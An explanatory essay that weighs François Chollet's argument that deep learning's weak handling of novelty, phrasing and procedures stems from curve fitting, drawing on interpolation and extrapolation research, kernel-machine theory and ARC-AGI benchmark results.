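# Whether deep learning's failures with novelty, phrasing and program inference are inherent to curve fitting

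## The claim and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the method behind most current image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Engineers define a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a computer tunes those numbers until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras and the ARC-AGI test of abstract reasoning, has argued since 2017 that systems built this way have weaknesses that making them larger will not fix. He sets out the argument in chapter 19 of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025). He says these systems adapt badly to situations unlike their training examples, react too strongly to the wording of a question, and do not learn procedures that work on every input. He attributes all three weaknesses to curve fitting, his term for what deep learning does.

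### How a model learns

A parametric model is a function of fixed form whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters. A simple example is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, where x is the input, y is the output and w is the only parameter. Changing w changes the slope of the line, but no value of w makes it curve. A neural network is also a parametric model, which passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by some parameters, adds others, and applies a simple fixed function to the result.

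Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that its outputs match a dataset. The loss measures the mismatch. Suppose the dataset holds one point, x = 2 and y = 6, and w starts at 1. The model then outputs 2 instead of 6, so the squared error, a common loss, is 4² = 16.

The loss as a function of w is (wx − y)², and its slope, or gradient, is 2x(wx − y). At w = 1, with x = 2 and y = 6, the gradient is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. Because the gradient is negative, raising w slightly lowers the loss, by about 16 times the change in w. Raising w to 1.01, for example, lowers the loss from 16 to about 15.84. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1, the new w is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The model now outputs 5.2, and the squared error has fallen from 16 to 0.64. Repeating the step brings w ever closer to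 3.

| Steps taken | w | Output for x = 2 | Squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 |

The step size matters. At 0.3 the first step would carry w past 3 to 5.8, and the squared error would rise to 31.36.

Real training differs from this mainly in size. The computer draws a random batch of examples, computes the loss and its gradient (the slope for each parameter), adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats with another batch. Calculus gives all the slopes together because every operation in the network is smooth. One could in principle adjust one parameter at a time, rerunning the model to see whether the loss fell, but Deep Learning with Python dismisses this as hopelessly inefficient for a model with thousands or billions of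 parameters.

"Curve fitting" is a fair and neutral description of this. Manning's *Principles of curve fitting*, a chapter of another deep learning textbook, presents linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight line to data, as the mother of all neural networks.

Different rules can fit the same data exactly and still make different predictions. If a dataset contains only the point (2, 6), then y = 3x, y = x + 4 and y = x² + 2 all fit it. At x = 10 they give 30, 14 and 102, and the dataset provides no reason to prefer one of them. More data would rule out some rules. The rule that training finds among the rest depends on the form of the model and the path that gradient descent takes. Much of the argument about deep learning is about how well that rule works on inputs far from the training data.

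After training, developers normally stop changing the parameters and put the model to use, and the model is then called frozen. If the model y = 3x is frozen, entering 10 always gives 30, even after a user points out that the right answer was 14.

### Language models and prompts

A language model is a parametric model that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Deep Learning with Python's *Language models and the Transformer* includes a miniature language model fitted to plays by Shakespeare. The training program cuts the plays into chunks of 100 characters and pairs each chunk with a copy of the text shifted by one character. The correct answer at each position is the next character, so nobody has to label the data. The model has about four million parameters and a vocabulary of 67 characters,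 and after twenty passes through the text it predicts the next character correctly around 70% of the time. To produce new text, a program runs the model in a loop, adding a likely next character to the input each time.

Large language models do the same with a dataset that covers a large part of the internet and with a couple of billion to trillions of parameters. Nearly all use the Transformer, a 2017 network design that computes a representation of each token by combining information from other tokens in the text.

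The prompt is the text a user supplies for the model to continue. OpenAI's developers noticed with their model GPT-2 that a prompt could substitute for training. In an example from Deep Learning with Python's *Text generation*, the prompt lists three English phrases with their French translations, then the word "cheese" without a translation, and the model supplies it. With the next model, GPT-3, a plain instruction to translate was often enough. The model's parameters do not change during this process. The prompt is input, like the x in y = wx, and Chollet and his critics disagree about whether a model whose parameters are fixed can learn something from it.

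### The three failures

Chollet thinks of a frozen model as a kind of database. Training fills it with facts and small text-processing routines, and a prompt works like an address that retrieves one of them, or a blend of neighbouring ones. He calls this blending interpolation, and whether it is all that a network does is disputed. Because nothing can enter the database after training, he concludes that the model cannot deal with something unlike its training data.

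Chollet's everyday example of the failure with novelty is the trick question of whether one kilo of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier. They weigh the same, and the question appears many times on the internet. He reports that for some months after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, it gave the same answer when asked about ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers. He takes this as a sign that the model was reproducing a memorised answer without regard to the numbers. Developers later fixed this prompt, and he says they fix such cases one at a time, with more than 25,000 people employed full time to review failures and write better answers. If he is right, single examples are poor evidence either way, because an old failure may since have been fixed and a correct answer may reflect a patch rather than a general improvement.

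Chollet uses the same database picture to explain sensitivity to phrasing. Two prompts that mean the same thing are slightly different addresses, so they can retrieve slightly different routines, one of which may work worse. He says that changing the names of people in a paragraph or variables in code can noticeably lower a model's performance. His main example is a puzzle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, since Alice is his sister too. He writes that models usually get this right with the numbers common in online versions, such as three brothers and two sisters, but soon go wrong with others.

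Changing M in the Alice puzzle changes the correct answer, though, so the puzzle is not quite a test of phrasing. It is more like the ten kilos of steel, where a small change to a familiar puzzle also made the familiar answer wrong. Changing only Alice's name would be a better test of phrasing, because a system that understood the question should give the same answer. Chollet calls the two failures closely related, but a model can have one without the other.

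The remaining failure concerns programs, meaning step-by-step procedures that give the right output for every valid input, such as column addition. To add 4357 and 8936, a child adds 7 and 6, writes 3, carries 1, and repeats the process in each column to the left, ending with 13,293. The procedure works for numbers of any length because each column needs only its two digits and the carry. Chollet says that a Transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of such sums becomes very accurate but never perfect, because it estimates the result from sums it has seen instead of carrying out the procedure. He puts the accuracy of state-of-the-art language models at about 70% when they cannot use a calculator or Python code, and says they do better on common digits. He does not say which models he means or how long the numbers were, so the figure is weak evidence by itself. Uneven accuracy across digits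 would be stronger evidence that the models do not follow the column method, since someone who follows it has no more trouble with an 8 than with a 1.

Chollet uses these examples to support a stronger claim, that scaling (increasing a model's parameters, training data and computation while keeping the method broadly the same) has brought no progress on any of the three problems "because these issues are inherent to curve fitting". His reasoning is roughly that models have grown by four or five orders of magnitude since he first raised the problems, yet the problems remain. Throughout that time, the models have been parametric curves fitted to a dataset by gradient descent. He concludes that the cause must lie in that kind of model, and that larger ones will have the same problems.

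Supporters of scaling point to scaling laws, the observed pattern that larger models trained on more data do predictably better. Chollet replies that the tests behind such results mostly reward memorisation, so a model that has stored more answers scores higher. He prefers the evidence from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the test taker must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. He estimates that language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while their scores on the 2019 version of the test rose only from 0% to about 10%.

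### From 2017 to 2025

Much of this had already appeared in May 2017, before large language models existed, in *The limitations of deep learning*, a Keras Blog post adapted from the first edition of the book. Chollet described a network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations and compared its work to uncrumpling a ball of paper. He argued that most programs one might want to learn have no such smooth form, or have one too complicated to learn from the available data, and that more layers and more data could "only superficially palliate" the problem. He used the term local generalization for networks' success on inputs close to their training data, and contrasted it with the extreme generalization of people, who can plan for situations they have never met.

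In 2017, Chollet inferred from the use of gradient descent that the mapping from inputs to outputs must be smooth. This does not strictly follow, because gradient descent needs the loss to vary smoothly with the parameters, not the output with the inputs. For example, it can fit w in a model that rounds x down to a whole number and multiplies the result by w, even though the output jumps as x changes. Ordinary networks are smooth in their inputs because of the operations engineers currently build them from, not because curve fitting requires it.

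Chollet also predicted in the 2017 post that a deep learning model could not be trained to read a product description and produce the code, even with millions of descriptions paired with their source code. That prediction has held up badly, since language models now routinely write software from plain descriptions. The corresponding part of the 2025 chapter omits the example but repeats, almost word for word, the general statement it illustrated, that most programs cannot take the form of a deep learning model. Chollet has also softened his claim about sorting slightly. In 2017 he called it "tremendously difficult" for a network to learn. In 2025 he says a network with the right design can learn it, but that the process is frustrating and needs a lot of data, and the network still makes occasional mistakes.

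The later text's additions come largely from experience with language models. The 2017 post already described the brittleness of image classifiers, with a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after imperceptible changes. By 2025 Chollet had extended the point to the wording of prompts and added the comparison with a database, the addition example and the record of ARC-AGI scores.

Chollet also made a concession that narrows the claim. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. It scored 76% on the 2019 version of ARC-AGI at about $200 per task, and 88% at more than $20,000 per task. Newer models have since passed both scores. Chollet accepted that o3 showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence, his term for the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He credited test-time adaptation,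 which is search, extended reasoning or further training that a system carries out on the task in front of it. His claim is therefore that a fitted curve cannot adapt when used on its own. It is unclear exactly what this covers, because a model that reasons at length may still have frozen parameters, and a reader has to decide whether its written working is part of the curve or an addition to it.

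### Two arguments that resemble it

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, uses the same phrase for a different complaint. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes him as saying that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". He argues that no number of observations alone can settle what would happen if someone intervened. For example, a shop's sales records do not show what doubling the price would do. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) develops this argument formally. He later told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that this restriction no longer holds for models trained on text, since text can contain causal information. Pearl's complaint concerns what the data can reveal,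 whereas Chollet's would apply even if the data contained everything a model needed.

An older argument, made by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, is that thinking requires structured symbols. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing in Nautilus in 2018, holds that the mind must be able to state a relationship over variables, such as x = y + 2, and apply it to any value of y. Marcus thinks such machinery could be built out of neurons, and he recommends hybrids of deep learning and symbol manipulation. Chollet also favours hybrids, but his claim is about how models are made. It would fail if gradient descent by itself produced reliable general procedures, whether or not their parts were called symbols.

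### What has to be settled

Chollet's claim combines an observation about how models behave, an explanation and a forecast, and it could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. The observation raises the question of whether current models still fail in these ways, and how often. The explanation raises the question of whether curve fitting causes the failures or whether the cause is more specific, such as gaps in the training data, the way a model splits numbers into tokens, or having to answer without working through intermediate steps. The forecast raises the question of whether errors shrink towards zero as models grow or level off at some rate. The answers may well differ between novelty, phrasing and programs, even though Chollet gives all three the same cause.

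## Whether a trained network only interpolates

Chollet's explanation of the three failures assumes that a trained network is a database that is reliable only near its training data. The chapter on Transformers in Deep Learning with Python adds that this database is "interpolative", which means it keeps its contents on one continuous surface, not in separate entries. Those contents include what he calls vector programs, functions that map one point in the model's internal space to another, such as a function that rewrites a poem in the style of Shakespeare. He accepts that users can get much more out of such a database than went in, although some of it will be false or meaningless.

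Chollet's conclusion that a network is reliable only near its training data is harder to reach because he includes procedures in what it stores. Unlike a blend of two stored answers, which lies between them, a blend of two stored procedures is a new procedure that may work far from any stored example. The procedure halfway between y = 2x and y = 4x is y = 3x, which is as exact at x = 1,000,000 as at x = 1. Chollet therefore needs a further claim about what the network interpolates between, and he bases it on the structure of natural data.

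### The manifold hypothesis

In *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a chapter of the book's 2021 edition, Chollet explains this structure with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. This allows 256⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with almost 1,900 digits, and very few of them look like handwriting. If each pixel counts as one dimension, every image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and the digits occupy a tiny part of it. That part is also connected, because a slightly altered 3 is still a 3, and a series of small changes can turn any digit into any other while every image along the way still looks more or less like a digit.

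A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, like a curved line or a bent sheet of paper. Specifying a point on a manifold can take far fewer coordinates than specifying a point in the space around it. For example, one number fixes a position along a curve, even if the curve winds through 784 dimensions. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lie on or near manifolds of low dimension. Chollet applies it to faces, voices and natural language as well as digits. It applies less directly to language, because sentences consist of separate tokens and there is no smooth path from one sentence to another until a model has turned the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers that give positions in a space).

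Interpolating along a manifold differs from averaging because the result stays on the surface where the data lie. The midpoint of a straight line between London and Tokyo is deep underground, while the midpoint of the shortest route over the Earth's surface is a place one could visit. Averaging two images of digits pixel by pixel usually gives two faint overlapping shapes, whereas the halfway point along the surface of digits is another digit-like shape. Chollet holds that gradient descent gradually bends the network's curve until it roughly matches the surface of the data, so the network can handle a new image by relating it to its neighbours on that surface.

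He therefore argues that the training data must cover the surface densely, especially near the boundaries between classes. With sparse data the network learns the wrong shape and interpolates wrongly. He tells readers never to expect from a network "anything more than crude interpolation between its training samples".

He also argues that generalization depends more on the data than on the model. To support this, he trains a network on MNIST images with randomly shuffled labels. The network fits the training images, but its accuracy on new ones does not improve. The experiment shows that a network can memorise, and that it cannot generalize where there is no pattern to find. It does not show how much the model's design matters when there is a pattern, and the design matters a great deal outside the range of the data.

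### Beyond the edge of the data

Many networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A graph of ReLU is a line with one bend. A ReLU network with a single input adds many of these bent lines together, so its output is a chain of straight segments. With enough segments, it can follow y = x² closely between −1 and 1, but past the last bend the output continues as a straight line. If that line passes through (1, 1) with a slope of 2, the slope of x² there, the output for larger x is 1 + 2(x − 1).

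| x | True value, x² | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Every ReLU network eventually becomes straight, because it has a finite number of bends. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that training does not place bends well outside the data, where they could continue a parabola for a while. The paper proves that, along any direction away from the origin, the output of a trained two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line, and the error in the slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. In the paper's experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range and failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

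These results fit Chollet's picture, but the same researchers also found that a ReLU network extrapolates correctly when the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In the idealised setting, a network with d inputs needs only 2d well-chosen examples to get a linear function right everywhere. For example, a network with one input can learn from x = 1 and x = −1 to give the correct output at x = 1,000,000.

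The researchers also replaced ReLU with an operation that squares its input. Two-layer networks then extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. The error at x = 3 therefore comes from a mismatch between the model's form and the function it has to learn. Fitting the model y = wx² by gradient descent to the same data between −1 and 1 is also curve fitting, and it would bring w to 1 and give the right answer of 9.

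Chollet could reply that in such cases the engineer supplied the rule by choosing the form. He says that a model contains only its training data and the assumptions built into its design. Xu and colleagues reach a similar view of graph neural networks, which process points and the links between them. These networks can find shortest paths on graphs larger than any in training, provided the designers build the task's non-linear steps into the network or its inputs. The reply is fair, but in making it Chollet would concede that a fitted curve can be reliable far from its data. It remains unclear whether a general-purpose design such as the Transformer has a form that suits many rules.

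The straight-line result does not settle that question for language models. A language model receives the number 3 as a token with its own vector, not as a position three units along an axis. Transformers also repeatedly rescale their internal numbers and combine information across tokens, which the two-layer proof does not cover.

### The convex-hull objection

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued against the idea that networks succeed by interpolating. They counted a new point as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data or on its edge, and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

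A theorem credited to Bárány and Füredi (1988) concerns N training points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point from the ball falls inside the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. This threshold is about 10¹³, or ten trillion points, for d = 100, and about 10¹¹⁵ for the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image.

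In fact, even ten trillion samples would be far too few. Each training point defines a smaller ball, whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to that point. A flat plane can separate any location outside all the smaller balls from the training data, so that location is outside the hull. The smaller balls therefore cover the whole hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume, which means that the hull of N points fills at most N/2^d of the large ball. With d = 100 and N = 10¹³, that is less than one part in 10¹⁷. The condition for a probability of 1 therefore cannot be right as stated. The number of samples required is at least of the order of 2^d, or 10³⁰ for d = 100, and Balestriero and colleagues give that order later in the paper. The correction strengthens their case, which needs only the other half of the theorem.

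They found the same pattern in real images, where the share of test images inside the hull fell rapidly as they considered more pixels. The share also fell as they used more of the 512 numbers with which a trained image network represents each picture. With 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, at least 90% of test images lay inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet (a large photo collection) and 0% for CIFAR (a set of small photos). Current language models typically represent each token with between 1,000 and 10,000 numbers, so by this definition they almost certainly extrapolate too. Since networks do well on points outside the hull, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a model will generalize.

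This refutes the claim that networks work only inside the convex hull of their training data, but Chollet means something else by interpolation. Suppose the training data are 360 points spaced one degree apart around a circle. A new point on the circle, halfway between two of them, lies outside their hull, because the hull's edge runs straight from one point to the next. Balestriero and colleagues would call this extrapolation. Chollet would call it interpolation on the manifold, because the new point is only half a degree from its neighbours along the circle. Balestriero and colleagues tested a similar case and found that even when data lie on a one-dimensional curve, the sample needed to keep new points inside the hull grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve winds through.

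### Testing the manifold version

Chollet's version avoids the objection but is hard to test, because nobody can see the learned manifold directly. If a correct answer counts as proof that the input lay near the training data on that manifold, and a wrong answer as proof that it did not, no result could count against his claim.

The transcript *podcast jeremy howard is bearish on llms* shows how broadly the word "interpolation" can be applied. It discusses a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, which a language model wrote in the programming language Rust. Some people had called it independent work because the model had no access to compiler source code while writing. A speaker replies that the training data contained a widely used compiler system many times over, and calls the conversion to Rust "an interpolation between parts of the training data".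 The speaker also says the model copied parts of that system, which anyone can check by comparing the two. It is much harder to check whether the whole compiler is an interpolation, since nearly all new software combines known techniques.

A proper test has to fix a measure of nearness before looking at the answers. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried this on small image classifiers. He took the 128 numbers in each classifier's last internal layer and trained a second network to compress them into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct them. When he fed the reconstructions back into the classifier, eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images, so the classifiers were interpolating even by the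 definition of Balestriero and colleagues.

Balestriero and colleagues had warned against judging interpolation from compressed data. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight common techniques. In the reduced versions, some corners fell inside the hull of the others, which made interpolation look more common than it was. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this problem by showing that the compression keeps what the classifier uses, but a point inside the compressed hull may still have been outside the original one.

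His more useful finding, which does not depend on the hull, is that the classifier was more likely to label a test image correctly the closer it was to the training images. This tendency was stronger in better classifiers, as Chollet's idea of local generalization predicts. However, by the last layer a classifier has already grouped images by class. A network that had learned a general rule in its earlier layers would also place new cases close to old cases with the same answer, so nearness in the last layer cannot show whether the network interpolated or used a rule. The experiment also took its test images from the same collections as the training images, so it provides little evidence about novel situations.

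The manifold version is testable if its supporters define nearness without relying on the network's success or its final internal sorting. For example, they could choose in advance tasks whose solutions are absent from the training data, as novelty benchmarks aim to do.

### Kernel machines

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gave the database picture what looks like a mathematical proof. A kernel machine compares a new input x with every training input xᵢ, using a measure of similarity K called the kernel. It then adds up the results:

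y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Each weight a sets how much one training example counts, and b is a starting value. Domingos proved that any model trained by gradient descent has approximately this form, and concluded that deep networks in effect memorise their training data and compare new inputs with it.

The proof tracks how the output for one input changes when training corrects the error on another. Both outputs depend on the same parameters, so a change that corrects one also moves the other. The effect is large if the two outputs respond to the parameters in similar ways. To measure this similarity, Domingos multiplies the two outputs' slopes with respect to each parameter and adds up the products. He calls the sum of these similarities over the course of training the path kernel.

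The line y = wx, fitted earlier to the point (2, 6) from a start of w = 1, is an example. The slope of the output with respect to w is x, so the similarity between the inputs 2 and 10 is 2 × 10 = 20. At the start, the slope of the squared error with respect to the output for x = 2 is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the output for x = 10 by 0.1 × 8 × 20 = 16, from 10 to 26. Later steps add 4, for a final output of 30, of which 10 comes from the untrained model and 20 from the one training example.

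The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely small training steps, and both the model and the loss must vary smoothly with the parameters. Domingos extends the proof to training on random batches but leaves other variants of gradient descent open. In an ordinary kernel machine the weights a and the value b are constants, but in his formula they depend on the new input x. This makes the formula so flexible that it rules out very little. It applies equally well to a network that has learned an exact rule and to one that has memorised examples, because it describes how training changed the output and does not limit what the output can be.

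How similarity is defined matters even more. Some kernels are fixed in advance and fall towards zero with distance. A machine with such a kernel behaves like Chollet's database, because far from every example the similarities vanish and its output is just b. The path kernel need not shrink with distance. In the example above, the similarity of 10 to the training input 2 is 20, while the similarity of 2 to itself is only 4. The training example therefore has more influence on the prediction at 10 than at 2, and the prediction at 10 is exactly right if the true rule is y = 3x. Domingos gives the case of a sine wave, where inputs at two peaks can be far apart and still count as similar.

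The path kernel also depends on the route the parameters take during training. The training data shape that route, so training helps determine which inputs count as similar. The kernel could in principle count two additions with entirely different digits as similar because both involve carrying a 1, and matching inputs this way would be hard to tell apart from applying a rule. Domingos argues that gradient descent only selects from features already implicit in the network's design, and doubts that it discovers new ones. But selecting the right features from a very large supply may be enough to learn a rule, so his theorem does not establish that networks are limited to recall.

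### A preference for simple functions

None of this explains which function training produces when many fit the data equally well. Statisticians use "interpolation" in yet another sense, for a model that fits its training data exactly. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) describes how researchers, including its author, were surprised that models able to memorise all their training data can still do well on new data. Chollet's 2021 chapter predicts that a network trained for long enough will memorise its data and stop generalising altogether. If models can fit their data exactly and still generalise, something other than the fit must lead training to useful functions.

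One proposed answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions among those that fit the data. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which ReLU networks learned functions with few straight segments. This offers an alternative to the database picture, because a network can be right far from its training data if the simple function it finds is also the true one.

Simplicity here depends on the model, though, and may not match a person's idea of it. Suppose the model y = ax + bx² starts with both parameters at zero and is fitted to the point (2, 6) by gradient descent. The rule y = 3x fits the point with only one term, but gradient descent arrives at y = 0.6x + 1.2x². This is because it changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, and at x = 2 a change in b has twice the effect of the same change in a. At x = 10 the fitted model gives 126, while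 y = 3x gives 30.

The two explanations predict different results when the true function changes but the distance from the data stays the same. If networks could only blend nearby examples, a ReLU network trained on inputs between −1 and 1 should do badly at x = 3 whether the true function is a straight line or a parabola. Xu and colleagues found that such networks extrapolated linear functions well and quadratic ones badly, as expected if they are biased toward straight lines.

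## Novel tasks and how frozen models do on them

Chollet calls language models helpless on tasks with no direct equivalent in their training data. Choosing such tasks in advance requires a definition of novelty.

### What makes a task novel

A task is novel for a system to the extent that the system cannot solve it by reusing what it learned in training or what its designers built in. Novelty therefore depends on the system as well as the task. For example, long division is novel to a child who knows only addition and subtraction, but becomes routine once the child has learned it.

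A task can be difficult or rare without being novel. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers on paper takes 400 single-digit multiplications and a great deal of care, but every step is familiar to anyone who knows the method. The population of a small village may appear only once in a model's training data, and the model may well get it wrong, but it would be missing a fact rather than a method.

A question can also be missing from the training data without being novel. The sum 48,213 + 77,906 may never have appeared online, but a system that has learned column addition can still solve it with the usual steps, and it may have memorised everything those steps require.

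A fault in what a model learned about familiar things is easily mistaken for a failure on novel ones, as one of Chollet's own examples shows. He writes in Deep Learning with Python that an image model trained on ImageNet will label a leopard-print sofa a leopard because sofas were not part of its training data. But the standard ImageNet categories include studio couches, so it is more likely that the model learned to recognise leopards mainly by their spots.

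Reapplying is harder to define. Chollet thinks that nothing is entirely without precedent, and that people understand new things by recombining a fairly small stock of ideas. Someone from the 17th century might describe a jet plane as a large, loud metal bird. On this view, a novel task requires a new combination of known ideas, and novelty is a matter of degree with no natural cut-off.

Chollet says that deep learning models have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time", but his own account of prompting suggests they have some. He says that when a user asks how to sort a list in Python and wants the answer in the style of a pirate, the model first retrieves the facts about sorting and then applies a stored routine for changing style. This combines two stored things, so the disagreement is about how much recombination a frozen model can do.

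### From local to extreme generalization

Chollet ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle.

| Generalization | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the inputs its programmers spelled out | A question-answering program made of if-then rules |
| Local | Variations that developers anticipated and the training data cover densely | A classifier of cats and dogs, given new photos |
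| Broad | Situations nobody anticipated, within one broad domain | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Radically new situations, with little or no new data | A person |

He places deep learning at the local level. The table includes what developers anticipated because developers can supply a solution in advance, either as code or as training data. He notes that with nearly unlimited data, even a program that copies the answer from the most similar stored example could play video games at a superhuman level. Skill at a fixed task is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would handle a different one.

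For this reason Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, not as skill itself. The definition takes account of priors, the knowledge a system starts with; experience, the information it has received since; and generalization difficulty, which reflects how far the situations it must handle go beyond both. In simplified form:

efficiency ≈ (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

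Suppose two systems each start with priors worth 10 units of information and reach the same skill at the same new game. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. Priors and experience add up to 20 units for the first system and 1,000 for the second, so the first is 50 times as efficient.

The full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute that length, so nobody can calculate a real system's score exactly. A practical test has to approximate the score by limiting priors and experience and setting unfamiliar tasks.

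A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is one manifestation of it. The doubt matters little here, because the question is whether frozen models can handle novelty, whatever that ability is called. A language model is trained on so much text that it could solve many novel tasks and still score poorly for efficiency. Success on such tasks would refute the claim that frozen models cannot adapt, but it would not show that they are intelligent in Chollet's sense.

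### How ARC-AGI works

Chollet developed ARC-AGI-1 in 2018 and 2019 as an approximation of this kind. Each task usually gives three or four example pairs of input and output grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The test taker then sees a new input and, according to the textbook, has three tries to produce the right output.

The following task is a simplified illustration. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

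```
            Input         Output
Example 1   2 0 0         0 0 2
            0 0 0         0 0 0
            0 0 0         0 0 0

Example 2   3 0 0         0 3 0
            3 3 0         0 3 3
            0 0 0         0 0 0

Test        0 0 0 0 0     ?
            4 4 0 0 0
            0 4 0 0 0
```

Several rules fit the first example. The output could be a mirror image of the input, or the coloured cell could have moved two columns to the right or slid to the edge. The second example rules out the mirror image, which would have put the top cell in the right-hand column, and the two-column move, which would have pushed part of the shape off the grid. Sliding the whole shape to the right-hand edge fits both examples. In the test grid, this moves the shape three columns, so the answer has 0 0 0 0 0 in the first row, 0 0 0 4 4 in the second and 0 0 0 0 4 in the third.

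Other rules still fit, including one that slides shapes of colours 2 and 3 but leaves colour 4 alone. People ignore that rule because they treat connected cells as a single object and expect objects to behave alike. ARC-AGI relies on such assumptions, including the idea of an object and basic geometry. Chollet calls them Core Knowledge and takes them to be innate. The tasks never require learned knowledge such as English.

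Each feature of the test corresponds to a part of Chollet's definition. Core Knowledge is supposed to give all test takers the same priors, and the small number of examples limits their experience of each task. Generalization difficulty comes from giving every task its own logic and hiding some tasks from developers. For example, in December 2024 ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run competitions on the test, evaluated OpenAI's model o3 on 100 semi-private tasks and 400 public ones. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the semi-private tasks were a check for overfitting, here meaning success only on tasks like those a developer has already seen.

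A task in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, can be unique and still not very novel. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, that the types of transformation follow statistical regularities, and that brute-force search can exploit the test. Someone who has practised on hundreds of grids will look for sliding, mirroring and recolouring straight away. The claim in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper about the third version, that no previously learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1 is therefore too strong.

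ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 to address these weaknesses. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists aims that include keeping the format and the reliance on Core Knowledge, having fewer tasks that near-trivial methods can solve, and collecting reliable data on human performance. The new tasks also require more steps. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with about 30 seconds for a task from the first version.

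This makes ARC-AGI-2 a harder test, but not necessarily a more novel one. Chollet says that a language model's success depends on a problem's familiarity, not its complexity. The survey's figures for ARC-AGI-1 do not clearly support this. More than 90% of systems solve its simple uniform transformations, while success rates are 40–60% on tasks that involve moving or reshaping objects and below 10% on tasks with several steps. Either complexity does matter or the simple transformations are also more familiar, and we cannot tell which from ARC-AGI scores alone.

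### Scores without extended reasoning

Chollet's main evidence is that ARC-AGI-1 scores rose from 0% with GPT-2 in 2019 to about 10% with GPT-4.5 in 2025, while models grew roughly 50,000-fold. That is an average gain of about two percentage points for each tenfold increase.

GPT-2's failure is a less informative starting point than it seems, because the model could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time. A single pair of 30 × 30 grids has 1,800 cells, so on the largest tasks GPT-2 could not have read even one complete example. Its failure on those tasks is not evidence about whether it could infer a rule.

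The end of the range is more useful, and results from other models tested around that time support it. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published in June 2025, includes three models that answered without extended reasoning. Grok 3 scored 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1, Llama 4 Maverick 4.4% and GPT-4.1-Nano 0%. Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick both scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model set to reason briefly, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so size was clearly not what the other three lacked most.

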